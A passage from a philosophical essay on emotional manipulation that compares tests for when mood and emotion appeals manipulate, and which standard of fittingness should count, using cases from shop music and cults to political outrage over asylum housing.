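A mood might also have an object the person is unaware of. Bonard (2022), in *The Rationality of Mood*, relies on an experiment by Öhman and Soares in which people with a phobia of snakes or spiders saw pictures for 20 or 30 milliseconds, too briefly to recognise them, and then rated their feelings on nine-point scales. After pictures of the animal they feared, they rated pleasantness at about 4 on average, compared with 7 in the other trials, arousal at about 5, compared with 2, and feeling in control at about 5, compared with 7. Bonard argues that the phobic participants were in an anxious mood about snakes or spiders without knowing it.

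If some everyday moods are like this, Nina's gloom may be about her father's decline, even though she thinks it is about nothing. In that case, it may fit. But judging whether a mood fits requires first working out what it is about, and the person in the mood can't settle that by introspection alone.

Lastly, a mood may be about a place or an occasion. In *The Intentionality of Moods*, Niikawa gives the example of feeling anxious in a strained meeting, where the anxiety seems to be directed at the meeting. Niikawa and Fernandez Velasco (2026), in *Atmospheres and the Intentionality of Moods*, propose that moods are directed at atmospheres. On this view, a persuader can easily induce a fitting mood by creating an atmosphere that merits it. If a casino uses lights and music to create an exciting atmosphere, its customers' excitement is fitting, but it might still lead them to misjudge their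 chances of winning.

None of these views seems right for all moods. Premise 2 is probably false for apprehension and irritability, but it may well be true for the cheerfulness that café music produces. A defender of the fittingness test therefore needs another way to assess moods like this cheerfulness, and could look at how they affect people's judgements.

### Weather, music and what people conclude from their feelings

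Psychologists call a feeling incidental when it comes from something other than what a person is judging. When someone test-drives a car to judge it, enjoyment that comes from the sunny weather is incidental, while enjoyment that comes from how well the car handles is not. In *Emotion and Rationality*, Pham reviews many experiments in which people treated incidental feelings as reactions to what they were judging.

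In the best-known study, from 1983, Schwarz and Clore surveyed people on sunny and rainy days. People reported greater satisfaction with their lives on sunny days, but the effect disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the weather. Their explanation, known as mood-as-information, is that people mistake a mood caused by the weather for a feeling about their lives, and stop treating it as evidence of their satisfaction once they notice the weather.

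Later tests have not supported the original result. In 2013, Lucas and Lawless analysed data from more than a million Americans and found no reliable effect of weather on life satisfaction. In 2017, Yap and colleagues reported nine direct and conceptual replications of research on mood and life satisfaction. Most found no significant effect, and the rest found much smaller effects than earlier studies had.

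People may still sometimes misread their moods. They have thought a great deal about their own lives, so a passing mood may affect their answers about them less than it affects their opinion of something unfamiliar. Pham reports that moods distort judgements of ambiguous things most, and describes an experiment in which people rated a soft drink more favourably after a pleasant film than after an unpleasant one. But Pham's review predates the large replications, so it is safer to conclude that people can misread their moods than that they usually do.

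Moods can also change how carefully people think. According to Pham, people in good moods tend to examine the content of persuasive messages less thoroughly, while mildly sad people tend to examine it more thoroughly. If so, a salesperson with a weak argument has a reason to cheer customers up, even if none of them mistake their good mood for liking the product.

Background music may influence shoppers without changing their mood. In 1982, Ronald Milliman reported an experiment in which a supermarket played slow music at some times and fast music at others. Shoppers took about 128 seconds to walk between two points in the store when the music was slow and about 109 seconds when it was fast, and sales were about 38% higher with slow music. Milliman didn't measure feelings, and shoppers may have bought more simply because they walked slowly enough to notice more things they wanted. The experiment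 covered only one store, so the size of the increase may not be typical.

### Judging what the mood leads to

One way to repair the fittingness test is to judge a mood by its intended effects. On this "downstream test", a persuader manipulates someone by changing their mood if the persuader intends the mood to make that person's emotions less fitting, their beliefs less accurate or their attention less relevant to the decision. The mood needn't be about anything. The test is incompatible with step 4's apparent implication that a persuader who tampers with a mood changes nothing else.

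Moods seem to have fairly specific effects on emotions. In *Affective Shifts*, Mitchell cites research in which irritability made people quicker to feel anger but not fear or sadness. A rival of Bill's who wanted Annie to quarrel with Bill could therefore keep interrupting her all afternoon, so that she was already irritable when Bill called late. Her anger at him might then be far too strong a response to a late call.

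Even if Annie's anger were the right strength, the rival might have distorted her overall response. Price observes that without her irritable mood, Annie might also have felt compassion for Bill's anxiety and pride that he relied on her. Under the extended test, Owen distorts a response in the same way when he talks only about the promise, but the rival does so without mentioning Bill at all.

Hatzimoysis worries that views on which moods are dispositions give no standard for judging a mood itself, even though the mood might explain why someone became angry. The downstream test also answers this worry, because a persuader's critics don't need such a standard if they can judge the anger the persuader expects the mood to produce.

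However, the test seems too lenient when the persuader sincerely believes in the conclusion. Suppose a car dealer thinks a car is excellent and plays cheerful music so that a hesitant customer will like the car as much as it deserves. The dealer is trying to make the customer's opinion more accurate, but through a feeling that has nothing to do with the car.

### Asking whether the target misreads the mood

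That example suggests a second repair. Under the "misreading test", a persuader manipulates people if he intends them to mistake an incidental mood for a response to the matter at hand. The dealer counts as manipulative under this test however good the car is, just as forging evidence is still forgery when the conclusion is true. A defender of Noggle's theory can accept this result, because the dealer is trying to mislead the customer about the source of the good feeling.

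Under this test, using music or a pleasant manner isn't always manipulative. Cohen points out that people smile at a clerk to get better service, and that this bypasses reason but isn't normally manipulative. A clerk who is more helpful because the smile pleased them hasn't necessarily misjudged anything. Similarly, a restaurant's music is part of the evening its diners are paying for, so they make no mistake if it helps them enjoy the evening. They would be mistaken if the music led them to think the fish was fresher than it was.

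But a mood can do damage even when no one misreads it. A customer may know that music made them cheerful and still be too cheerful to examine a contract carefully. A dealer who relies on this, expecting the customer to overlook a bad clause, fails the downstream test but passes the misreading test. It therefore makes more sense to combine the two tests than to choose between them.

### A calm voice and slow music

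Suppose a man rings the emergency services because his kitchen is on fire. He is screaming and can't take in the dispatcher's questions. She speaks slowly, in a low and even voice, hoping he will calm down enough to get his children out.

She passes the misreading test, because she doesn't want him to take his growing calm as evidence that the fire is harmless. She is telling him to leave at once. The downstream test is less straightforward. If his panic is stronger than even a house fire merits, calming him makes his fear more fitting and helps him attend to the exits. But a fire near one's children may merit intense fear, and he may need to feel less fear than that to follow instructions. Calming him that much would improve his attention but make his fear less fitting.

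A defender could say that the dispatcher is trying only to free his attention, and foresees but does not intend that he will be less afraid than he should be. This defense fails if she deliberately reduces his fear in order to free his attention. On Noggle's 1996 view, temporarily making him less afraid than he should be would be manipulation, though perhaps permissible. That verdict is tolerable, but many people would deny that she is manipulating him at all.

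The same voice is easier to condemn when an insurance company uses it. Suppose the company knows it has wrongly refused a claim, and makes the synthetic voice on its phone line soothing so that the caller will stop being angry and give up. The company fails the downstream test because it wants the caller to feel less anger than the refusal merits. It also fails the misreading test if it hopes the caller will think, "I don't feel very upset, so it can't be that unfair."

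Slow music in a shop is harder to judge because it could work in several ways. If it only slows customers down so that they notice things they have good reason to buy, the shop passes both tests. If the owner hopes customers will mistake feeling relaxed for liking the goods, the shop fails the misreading test. If the owner wants them to spend more than they think sensible, he is working against Noggle's ideal for desire, whatever the music does to their mood.

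Many shop owners probably play slow music simply because it increases sales, with no theory of why it does. Such an owner isn't trying to cause a misreading, an unfitting emotion or a foolish purchase, so the music isn't manipulation under either test. It might be under Gorin's condition, because that concerns whether a persuader's means track reasons.

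## Whose judgement of fit counts

Noggle judges persuaders by their own beliefs about what fits, so on his theory, cheerful music might be manipulative when the pessimistic café owner plays it but not when the optimist does. It isn't obvious that a persuader's opinion should matter this much, since a crowd frightened by a baseless story is no better off if the speaker believes it.

Suppose Ben's landlord charges him £400 for a boiler repair, and Ben is only mildly annoyed. Rosa, who wants to let him her spare room, tries to make him angry enough to move out. There are three standards by which one could judge her appeal:

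- Under an objective standard, it matters whether the landlord has really done something that merits Ben's anger.
- Under the target's standard, it matters whether Ben thinks he ought to be that angry.
- Under the persuader's standard, it matters whether Rosa thinks Ben ought to be that angry.

Noggle considers all three standards and chooses the persuader's. He doubts that there are objective criteria for emotions, and thinks it unpromising to wait for somebody to find them.

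The target's standard works badly when the target has poor judgement, though it may seem the most respectful because it doesn't let anyone else decide how Ben should feel. Suppose a husband thinks jealousy is right whenever his wife talks to another man. Under his own standard, nobody could manipulate him into jealousy about her conversations, because each attempt would bring him closer to how he thinks he should feel. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, makes a similar point about belief. If someone lies to a person who already believes the lie, the target is no worse off by their own standard, but the liar has still acted manipulatively.

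A standard based on the target's judgement must also specify when that judgement is made. If Othello's later opinion of his jealousy counts, Iago's appeal becomes legitimate once he has convinced Othello. If only the earlier opinion counts, a friend who truthfully reveals an affair is a manipulator, because the betrayed spouse had thought there was nothing to be jealous about. One could avoid both results by taking the target's general view of what merits jealousy and applying it to the facts, but that brings back much of the objective standard.

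The persuader's standard also needs careful wording. Suppose a motivational coach thinks people should feel whatever makes them successful, and so fills a bad singer with pride. If the coach's own ideal for emotions counts, hardly anything the coach does could be manipulative. Dunstan discusses a similar character, Casanova, who thinks the ideal beliefs are whichever ones his current love interest finds attractive. Dunstan's solution is to hold the ideals fixed for everybody and let the persuader's opinion settle only how they apply. Whether the coach is manipulative then depends on whether the coach thinks the singer's voice merits the pride, not on whether the coach thinks the pride will do the singer good.

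### Two arguments for the persuader's standard

Whether someone is lying depends on whether they believe what they say, not on whether it is true. A person who says the bank is closed while believing it is open is lying, even if it turns out to be closed. Noggle thinks the same should hold for manipulating people's beliefs. Otherwise, a person could manipulate by saying something they took to be true and relevant, or tell a sneaky lie without manipulating. If the persuader's beliefs determine whether an attempt to influence beliefs is manipulative, symmetry suggests that they also determine whether an attempt to influence emotions is.

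The scope of this argument depends on whether manipulating is more like lying or deceiving. People can lie unsuccessfully, and even while accidentally telling the truth, but deceiving someone normally means getting them to believe something false. If manipulating is like deceiving, the facts matter too. But Noggle is defining acting manipulatively, which is more like lying.

Noggle also argues that, given the purpose of moral rules, it makes little sense to forbid something if people can't tell when they are doing it. Rosa may not know how angry Ben thinks he should be, and she could be wrong about the bill, but she can know what she herself thinks. So under the persuader's standard, the persuader can always know whether she is acting manipulatively.

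This seems a better argument for excusing people who couldn't have known than for saying they broke no rule. A rule against giving patients drugs they are allergic to makes sense even though a doctor can break it unknowingly, because it gives doctors a reason to check.

Persuaders may also know less about their own minds than the argument assumes. Dunstan describes Joe, who tells his wife that she is up for promotion only because her supervisor finds her attractive, and that she looks disgusting in her new clothes. Joe denies manipulating her until counselling leads him to see that he was running her down because his own self-esteem was low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a gentler example from Kate Manne. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to.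 If these descriptions are right, a counsellor or a relative may recognise the persuader's motive before the persuader does. Joan might still be innocent under the persuader's standard, since she may well think her relatives ought to feel guilty.

### Four versions of Rosa's appeal

The table compares the objective standard with the persuader's standard.

| | Rosa believes the anger fits | Rosa believes the anger doesn't fit |
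|---|---|---|
| The anger fits | The landlord has inflated the bill, and Rosa knows it. She isn't manipulating Ben under either standard. | The landlord has secretly inflated the bill. Rosa thinks it is fair but hints that he is a crook. She is manipulating Ben under the persuader's standard only. |
| The anger doesn't fit | The bill is fair, but a plumber has mistakenly told Rosa that the repair should cost £50. She is manipulating Ben under the objective standard only. | The bill is fair, and Rosa knows it but hints that the landlord is a crook. She is manipulating Ben under both standards. |

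The table leaves out what Ben thinks, so the target's standard could give either result in any of the four cells. By that standard, Rosa manipulates him in all four if he thinks nobody should ever get angry about money, and in none if he thinks every landlord's bill merits fury.

The objective standard and the persuader's standard differ only over honest mistakes and accidental successes.

### The sincere racist and the sincere advertiser

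Under the persuader's standard, someone who appeals to an emotion he sincerely but wrongly thinks is fitting isn't being manipulative. Noggle accepts that this applies to a racist who tries to stir up racial fear, if he sincerely thinks the fear fits. Calling him a manipulator would be like calling someone a liar for saying what they mistakenly believe. Noggle would instead criticise him for being a racist, and adds that he may be worse than someone who only pretends to be one, because he really holds the pernicious beliefs.

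Many people will still want to say that he manipulates his audience. A defender of the persuader's standard can agree with them about a lot of real racists, because someone who is sincere about a general view may not be sincere in each appeal. Suppose he thinks that a minority is dangerous, but shows his audience a photograph of a riot that he knows took place in another country. Or suppose he thinks the danger merits a fear level of 5, but aims for 9 to get more people to vote. In both cases, he is manipulating them by his own standards. So on Noggle's view, a racist avoids manipulation only if he thinks that all the fear he tries to arouse is fitting, in strength as well as in kind. But such people presumably exist, and Noggle has to say that two speakers can give the same speech to the same effect while only the cynical one acts manipulatively.

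The philosopher Gillian Brock suggested a different counterexample to Noggle, a sincere advertiser who uses nonrational persuasion. Noggle replies that the advertiser's sincerity keeps the influence from being manipulative, though he jokes that there may be no such advertisers. He compares the advertiser with an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat, and who is wrong but isn't lying.

An advertiser can sincerely think that a car is excellent and still know that it doesn't merit the longing their advertisement arouses by showing a mountain road and a beautiful couple. Noggle's reply protects only an advertiser who thinks the car merits that longing.

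The reply is also less satisfying here than in the racist's case. Even if the racist isn't a manipulator, his racism explains what is wrong with his speech. The advertiser may have no comparable vice, so anyone who objects to the advertisement must find another fault in it or accept that it is merely silly. Noggle allows that some advertising practices might be immoral without being manipulative, but he doesn't say what would make them immoral.

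### Honest mistakes and lucky schemers

Some philosophers and legal scholars prefer an objective standard. In *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences*, Hanna (2015) suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of nonrational influence that makes the target's deliberation worse. The persuader must choose the influence deliberately but need not believe that it worsens deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia places Sunstein on the same side. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Sunstein calls an action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This definition mentions neither fit nor the persuader's beliefs.

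Hanna's best example is a cult leader who uses the usual recruiting tactics and sincerely thinks they help recruits see the truth. Hanna doubts his sincerity is enough to clear him of manipulation. Dunstan, who defends the persuader's standard, replies that some of these tactics can't be used sincerely. One is love bombing, in which members shower a newcomer with affection that they will later withdraw. A leader who orders this knows the affection is exaggerated, so he knowingly misleads recruits about it even if he thinks they will be better off in the end.

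This reply works for feigned affection, but not for every tactic. Suppose the leader keeps recruits awake all night describing damnation, and sincerely thinks both that the terror is fitting and that exhaustion clears the mind. He believes nothing he does to them is harmful, so under the persuader's standard he isn't manipulating them. That is hard to believe, and this example is probably the best case for an objective standard.

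Honest mistakes, such as the neighbour's false flood warning, support the other side. Dunstan points out that scholars once believed, apparently with good reason, that health depended on a balance of four bodily humours. Under an objective standard, everyone who taught this to apprentices was manipulating them. Hanna could answer that teachers mostly used arguments, which aren't nonrational influence. But that answer wouldn't cover a physician who frightened a patient into treatment by vividly describing the effects of too much black bile. Dunstan adds that religions contradict one another, so at least some sincere preachers must be spreading falsehoods, and it seems absurd to call them manipulators just for being wrong.

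A defender of the objective standard could count only mistakes that a reasonable person would have avoided. This would excuse the neighbour and the physician, but probably not the racist or the cult leader. The compromise is attractive, but the standard would no longer be purely objective, because it would depend on what evidence the persuader had.

The lucky schemer is also a problem for the objective standard. In one version of the story, Rosa thinks the bill is fair but calls the landlord a crook anyway, and he happens to be one. Ben's anger fits, so if only objective fit matters, she hasn't manipulated him. Yet she was trying to mislead him, and failed only because the landlord was dishonest.

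One might reply that Ben's anger, though fitting, is badly grounded if it rests on Rosa's baseless hint, just as a true belief is badly grounded if it rests on a forged document. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo similarly thinks that manipulators sometimes get people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. But suppose the hint makes Ben look at the bill again, and he spots the inflated charge himself. His anger is then both fitting and well grounded, yet Rosa was scheming just as much.

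### Acting manipulatively and being manipulated

Perhaps neither standard gets every case right because people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this view to Anne Barnhill, who suggests that people sometimes require the target's state of mind to be faulty in fact and sometimes only in the persuader's opinion. People call Rosa manipulative for her scheming, even though Ben's anger fits. They also say that the racist manipulated his audience, even though he meant every word.

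If Barnhill is right, collecting more examples won't settle the dispute. Noggle allows that readers who don't share his intuitions can take his account as a recommendation about how to use the word, and judge it partly by its usefulness. Different standards may then suit different purposes. Someone deciding how to behave, or whom to blame, needs something like the persuader's standard. A regulator who wants to protect the public from unwarranted fear may find an objective standard more useful, because the fear can do the same damage whether or not the persuader thinks it is warranted.

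Another way to keep both uses is to separate acting manipulatively from being manipulated. Noggle treats acting manipulatively as basic and defines it by the persuader's intention. One could then define being manipulated partly by the state the target ends up in. If a cynical politician tries to terrify a crowd and the crowd laughs, he has acted manipulatively but hasn't manipulated anyone. That result is easy to accept, and it matches the difference between lying and deceiving someone.

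It is harder to accept that people can be manipulated when nobody has acted manipulatively. On a broad definition, the sincere racist's listeners are manipulated simply because he has given them an unfitting fear. But by the same definition, the neighbour's false flood warning manipulates the whole street, and it is more natural to say that the neighbour misled people. An advantage of the broad definition is that it can cover persuaders that may have no beliefs about fit, such as the algorithms that select social media posts. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation suit many of these cases badly because they presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude.

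For human persuaders, a narrower definition seems better. A person is manipulated if someone acts manipulatively toward them and their state of mind becomes faulty as a result. On this definition, the racist misleads his listeners but doesn't manipulate them. They still have a serious complaint against him, since he made them afraid when he had no good reason to think they should be. If Ben finds the inflated charge for himself, he hasn't been manipulated either, although Rosa acted manipulatively.

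### Careless and convenient beliefs

The persuader's standard is most worrying when the persuader's belief is careless or convenient. Suppose Rosa sincerely thinks the landlord is cheating Ben, but only because she wants a lodger. She hasn't looked at the bill, which is lying on Ben's kitchen table. On Noggle's account, someone who is sincere isn't acting manipulatively, even if their view is culpably false.

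Dunstan would extend the account to cover recklessness. In Dunstan's example, a busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup is vegan without knowing whether it is, and it turns out to contain butter. Dunstan thinks this is manipulative but isn't a lie, because the waiter neither knew nor cared. Dunstan proposes that people act manipulatively whenever they intentionally influence someone without intending to keep that person from falling short of the ideals. This seems too broad. A woman who truthfully complains about her boss to get some sympathy may think the sympathy is fitting without having formed any intention to keep her listener's emotions fitting.

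The waiter's case may not require the change anyway. Noggle's definition of lying covers any assertion that the speaker doesn't believe and wants someone else to believe, so the waiter was lying if he had no belief either way. The parallel for emotions suggests that a persuader manipulates by trying to arouse an emotion they don't believe is fitting, even if they don't believe it is unfitting either. This would count many indifferent persuaders as manipulators, as Klenk's account does by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence. It wouldn't count Rosa as one, because she believes Ben's anger fits.

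Other proposals might. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Marcia Baron's view that it can be enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. Rosa seems to meet that condition. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that an account like Noggle's has to consider whether the persuader's beliefs about what is ideal for the target are valid, and proposes requiring persuaders to identify with the target. This could help with the mother who thinks that one missed lunch merits guilt of 8, since trying to see the lunch as her son sees it might correct her. It would probably help less with the sincere racist, who may share his listeners' outlook completely and identify with them easily.

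Convenient beliefs also make it hard to tell a sincere persuader from a fraud. Dunstan describes a television preacher who has warned for ten years that the world could end any day, sells survival supplies on the same show, and has become wealthy. Dunstan thinks her financial stake supports presuming that she is a manipulator. But it might equally explain why she is sincere, since people easily come to believe what they profit from.

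It is probably best to separate whether Rosa is acting manipulatively from whether she is to blame. If her belief is sincere, she isn't acting manipulatively, just as a gossip isn't lying when he repeats a false rumour he hasn't checked. Her sincerity doesn't excuse her for turning Ben against a possibly innocent landlord when she could have read the bill in a minute. How much a persuader ought to check presumably depends on how easy checking is and how much harm the emotion could do.

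Rosa's defence also works only if she really has the belief. If she avoided the bill because she feared what it would show, she probably suspected that the anger didn't fit. Someone who suspects that and carries on is more like the schemer than like the neighbour who passed on the flood warning.

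## Appeals to outrage and fear when people disagree about what fits

Rosa could have read a bill to find out whether the landlord deserved Ben's anger. Political anger is often harder to judge, because people who have read the same documents may still disagree about whether anyone has done wrong. Noggle's examples of what people commonly call manipulation include a leader's appeal to xenophobia in support of restrictive immigration policies. But many supporters of such policies think that their feelings fit and that their opponents are the ones exploiting emotion.

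Suppose a government leases a hotel in a small, poor town to house 300 asylum seekers. Helen, a local councillor, wants to stop the plan. She argues that citizens are entitled to decide together who joins them and on what terms. The ministry promised to consult the town, then signed the lease in secret. It also passed over richer towns where people don't wait six weeks to see a doctor, as they do here. Helen, who doesn't blame the asylum seekers, wants residents to feel outraged at the ministry and afraid for the services they rely on.

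David, who teaches at the local school, supports the plan. He argues that the asylum seekers have fled war and persecution, and that their claim to safety outweighs a longer wait for a doctor. The surgery was overstretched long before this, because one government after another underfunded it. He wants residents to feel outraged at politicians who treat people in danger as a nuisance, and afraid of what will happen to these families if the country sends them back.

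Helen and David might disagree for three different reasons.

| What they disagree about | Outrage at the ministry | Fear about the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Did the ministry break a promise? | How much longer will patients wait? |
| Values | Does a town have a right to be consulted about who lives there? | Would a change in the town's character be a loss? |
| Whether anything merits the emotion | Does all anger involve a mistaken wish for revenge? | Rarely disputed, since nearly everyone thinks danger merits fear |

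One can often tell the first two apart by asking what would change people's minds. If residents learn that crime is very unlikely to rise and remain just as afraid, they may be showing probability neglect, or they may have been afraid of something else all along.

Evidence can in principle settle the facts, but not the values. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, points out that people often get angry when they don't get something they think they are entitled to, and that their anger can be justified only if they really are entitled to it. We therefore need an independent theory of morality to judge it. Bertram thinks that anger at governments for neglecting poor regions is appropriate, but that anger at the mere presence of immigrants is not, because it assumes that the place belongs to the people who are angry. Helen's speech appeals to the first kind of anger, though some of her listeners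 may feel the second.

### Whether anything merits anger

The third disagreement is the most philosophical. In 1965, the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley debated at the Cambridge Union whether the American dream had been achieved at the expense of black Americans. Baldwin spoke as if he had picked the cotton and built the railroads, under someone else's whip, for nothing. Buckley agreed that the situation was dreadful, but told black Americans to concentrate on what they could do next and warned that a confrontation would end in violence.

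Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, calls this kind of objection the counterproductivity critique. It holds that people shouldn't get angry if their anger will make things worse. Srinivasan accepts for the sake of argument that anger often does make things worse, but argues that it can still be "apt", her word for fitting. She compares the critic to an unfaithful lover who says that getting angry will only lead to more cheating. Even if that is true, it doesn't affect whether the cheating merits anger.

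Srinivasan gives several conditions for apt anger, though not a complete definition. There must be a real moral violation, and the angry person must know about it. The anger must also be a response to that violation, so someone who gets angry at everything a friend does isn't aptly angry about the friend's lie. And the anger must be proportionate to the violation.

The third condition matters for persuasion. Suppose the ministry did break its promise to the town, but residents are furious only because of a false rumour that the minister took a bribe. The broken promise gives them good reason to be angry, but it isn't why they are angry, so Srinivasan would call their anger inapt. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, rejects the requirement that a person's reason for being angry match the fact that justifies the anger. If Fakhoury is right, anger at injustice may sometimes be apt even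 when the angry person has misidentified what is wrong.

Srinivasan also thinks that apt anger is valuable in itself, much as appreciating beauty is. Someone who fulfilled every moral duty but felt nothing about injustice would be missing something. Victims whose anger would bring them more harm therefore have to choose between appreciating the injustice and improving their situation, and she thinks having to make this choice is a further injustice. She concludes that critics like Buckley must explain why victims should always choose prudence, but not that victims should always choose anger.

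Martha Nussbaum objects to anger itself rather than to its effects, arguing that it normally includes a wish for the offender to suffer. In a review titled *Anger and Forgiveness*, after Nussbaum's book, Thomason explains that this wish can lead in two directions. On the "road of payback", the angry person imagines that hurting the offender will somehow make up for the harm, which Nussbaum calls magical thinking. On the "road of status", the angry person wants to bring the offender down, which she calls narcissistic.

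These criticisms are not equally relevant to whether anger is fitting. If anger always involves a false belief that revenge undoes harm, it is always mistaken. But even if wanting to humiliate someone is narcissistic, that doesn't show that anger is unfitting, and inferring that it does would be the moralistic fallacy. Nussbaum could reply that a person obsessed with status overvalues it, which would be a mistake as well as a vice.

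Nussbaum allows one rare exception, "Transition-Anger", whose whole content is that something is outrageous and must change. In a 2018 lecture reported in Victoria University of Wellington's *Anger, and the politics of blame*, she compared it to the reaction of loving parents, who are outraged when their child hits a playmate but don't hit the child back. She admitted that people do not always love their fellow citizens this way.

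Srinivasan doubts that ordinary anger requires a wish for revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to recognise the betrayal, which may hurt, without wanting the friend to break a leg. This seems right about a lot of anger between friends. According to Olson, D'Arms and Jacobson agree with Nussbaum that anger aims at retaliation, but still think it sometimes fits. So even if Nussbaum is right about what angry people want, showing that nothing merits anger requires a further argument.

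The philosopher Myisha Cherry defends a kind of anger at racism she calls "Lordean rage", after the poet Audre Lorde. In Publishers Weekly's *A Philosopher Makes the Case for Rage*, she describes it as a fitting response to real moral wrongdoing, aimed at people who commit racial injustice or are complicit in it. Its goal is change, and its perspective is meant to include everyone. She contrasts it with "wipe rage", in which people hate a group and want to eliminate it, even if only socially.

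Cherry has to explain how to tell the two apart, since people who feel wipe rage also think they are in the right. When Warburton asked her about this in *The best books on Anger at Racial Injustice*, she answered that people go too far when their demands infringe on other people's freedoms and opportunities. After the US Supreme Court outlawed segregated schools, for example, some areas closed their schools rather than let black and white children attend together. Her answer works well for the school closures, but Helen and David would each say the other's demands infringe on somebody's opportunities.

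The table shows how the three philosophers would probably classify Baldwin's speech and Helen's.

| | Baldwin's speech | Helen's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan | It appeals to apt anger, even if the anger makes things worse. | It appeals to apt anger if the ministry really wronged the town. Any anger it stirs up at the asylum seekers is misdirected. |
| Cherry | It appeals to Lordean rage, because it targets racial injustice and seeks change. | It isn't about racism, so it can't be Lordean. It is wipe rage if hatred of the newcomers lies behind it. |
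| Nussbaum | It is Transition-Anger if it seeks only recognition and change. Any wish to see white Americans suffer is mistaken. | It is Transition-Anger if Helen wants a proper consultation. Any wish to see the minister humiliated is mistaken. |

All three can approve of some outrage at what Baldwin described, so they disagree less about his case than it first appears. Their disagreement matters more when a speaker wants the audience to enjoy the thought of someone suffering.

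Srinivasan's application of her theory is more controversial. In *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025), an interview about the paper, she says that some Trump voters are angry about losing a traditional, racially homogeneous America to which nobody is entitled, and that this anger is inapt. Others, she says, are angry about real economic hardship but direct their anger at migrants instead of at the oligarchs she holds responsible. Many conservatives would dispute both what people are entitled to and who is to blame, and her conditions can't settle either question. A blog post, *Amia Srinivasan's contribution to conservative thought* (2022), argues that her framework tends to support rather conservative conclusions.

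### Whether the charge of manipulation adds anything

A sceptic might conclude that accusing political opponents of manipulation only restates the political disagreement. David thinks Helen is arousing unfitting outrage because he thinks the ministry did nothing seriously wrong. Helen thinks the same about him because they disagree about asylum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about a plan that is seriously immoral. If so, people who disagree about whether eating meat is seriously immoral will also disagree about whether a campaign that makes meat-eaters feel guilty is manipulative.

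Partisanship probably makes this worse. In an online survey experiment, Yilmaz, Bliuc and Courtney found that people's trust in political messages depended more on partisanship than on whether the messages told an emotional story of victimhood. They measured trust and credibility, not judgements of manipulation, but those judgements are unlikely to be much less partisan.

The accusation can also be a way of avoiding an argument. Srinivasan observes that a bigot who says a woman is angry only because she is shrill tries to explain her anger, when she may be able to justify it. Someone who says residents are angry only because Helen wound them up does much the same.

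One response is to give feeling a smaller role in politics. In her book *Against Affect*, described in the University of Birmingham's *Being motivated by emotion is not helping us make good political decisions*, Lisa Downing argues that both left and right exploit people's feelings, and that public debate should restore reason as its ideal. But Dow warns that requiring dispassionate persuasion tends to amplify the voices of people who are already privileged. For example, a minister with a private doctor can probably discuss waiting times more calmly than a resident who has been in pain for six weeks.

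The sceptic's objection is weaker against Noggle's standard than against an objective one. If Helen privately thinks the ministry behaved properly, she is manipulating residents, and David could show this without winning the argument about asylum. But when both speakers are sincere and disagree only about values, the sceptic seems right. David should then say that Helen is wrong about what the ministry owes the town.

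### Judging sincerity

If sincerity matters this much, perhaps critics should judge only whether speakers mean what they say. Keith Dowding has the most detailed proposal of this kind, in *Emotional appeals in politics and deliberation* (2018). As Noggle reports it, an appeal to emotion is neither coercive nor manipulative if it meets two conditions:

1. Whatever arouses the emotion in the listener also aroused it in the speaker.
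2. The emotion the speaker expresses is genuine.

In earlier work, Dowding also required speakers to aim at finding the truth or reaching agreement, which means being willing to change their own minds.

The first condition requires the speaker and the audience to share the grounds for an emotion as well as the emotion itself. Noggle imagines a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may become citizens and vote for the other party, but who tries to frighten voters by portraying immigrants as criminals. This appeal fails the condition because the politician and the voters would fear immigration on different grounds.

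Helen and David can both meet Dowding's conditions, so a critic can clear them of manipulation without deciding who is right about the hotel. But the conditions are only meant to be enough to rule out manipulation, so an appeal that fails them may still be innocent. Suppose Helen, who has no children, tells parents about crowded classrooms. She thinks crowding is a good reason for them to worry, but it isn't what worries her. Her appeal fails the first condition, yet it hardly seems manipulative. The sincere racist, however, meets all the conditions, so he is cleared of manipulation, as he is under Noggle's theory.

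Noggle raises a further problem for accounts that depend on the speaker's attitudes. Dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement, and it isn't clear whose feelings or beliefs should count. If the candidate is sincere but the scriptwriter is cynical, critics could blame the scriptwriter for acting manipulatively, but they still wouldn't know whether to call the advertisement itself manipulative.

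Sincerity is also hard to judge from outside. Buckley joked that Baldwin had put on a British accent for the debate, and Srinivasan reads the joke as hinting that Baldwin was faking his identification with other black Americans. Such suspicions may be common even among allies. In six preregistered experiments about climate change, Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov found that people were generally sceptical of emotions that others expressed. The experiments had 6,400 participants in total, according to Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas*. Participants rated expressions of fear or sadness as less authentic and less appropriate than neutral ones, even when they agreed with the message. If people doubt the sincerity even of those they agree with, their doubts about an opponent's sincerity are weak evidence of manipulation.

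### Allowing a range of reasonable responses

Another way to avoid empty accusations is to accept that several responses to the same event can be reasonable. The range of fitting strengths discussed earlier assumed shared values, so here it would have to widen to include responses based on different values. David might think the broken promise merits anger of 2 out of 10, but accept that a reasonable person who cares more about local democracy could put it at 6. He would then have no grounds for accusing Helen of manipulation just because she tries to raise people's anger to 6.

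This would make political argument more civil, but someone still has to decide which values are reasonable. Most people would exclude the view that a foreigner's mere presence is an offence. They would do so on moral grounds, though, and people who hold that view will say that this repeats the original disagreement.

The range also doesn't excuse Helen if she aims at 6 while thinking 6 is too much, so it is more useful for deciding when to accuse others than for deciding what to do oneself.

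### Stating the ground of the emotion

A third proposal is that persuaders should state what merits the emotion, so that listeners can dispute it. Helen would have to say that the ministry promised a consultation and didn't hold one, and that towns have a right to be consulted. David could then check the first claim and argue against the second.

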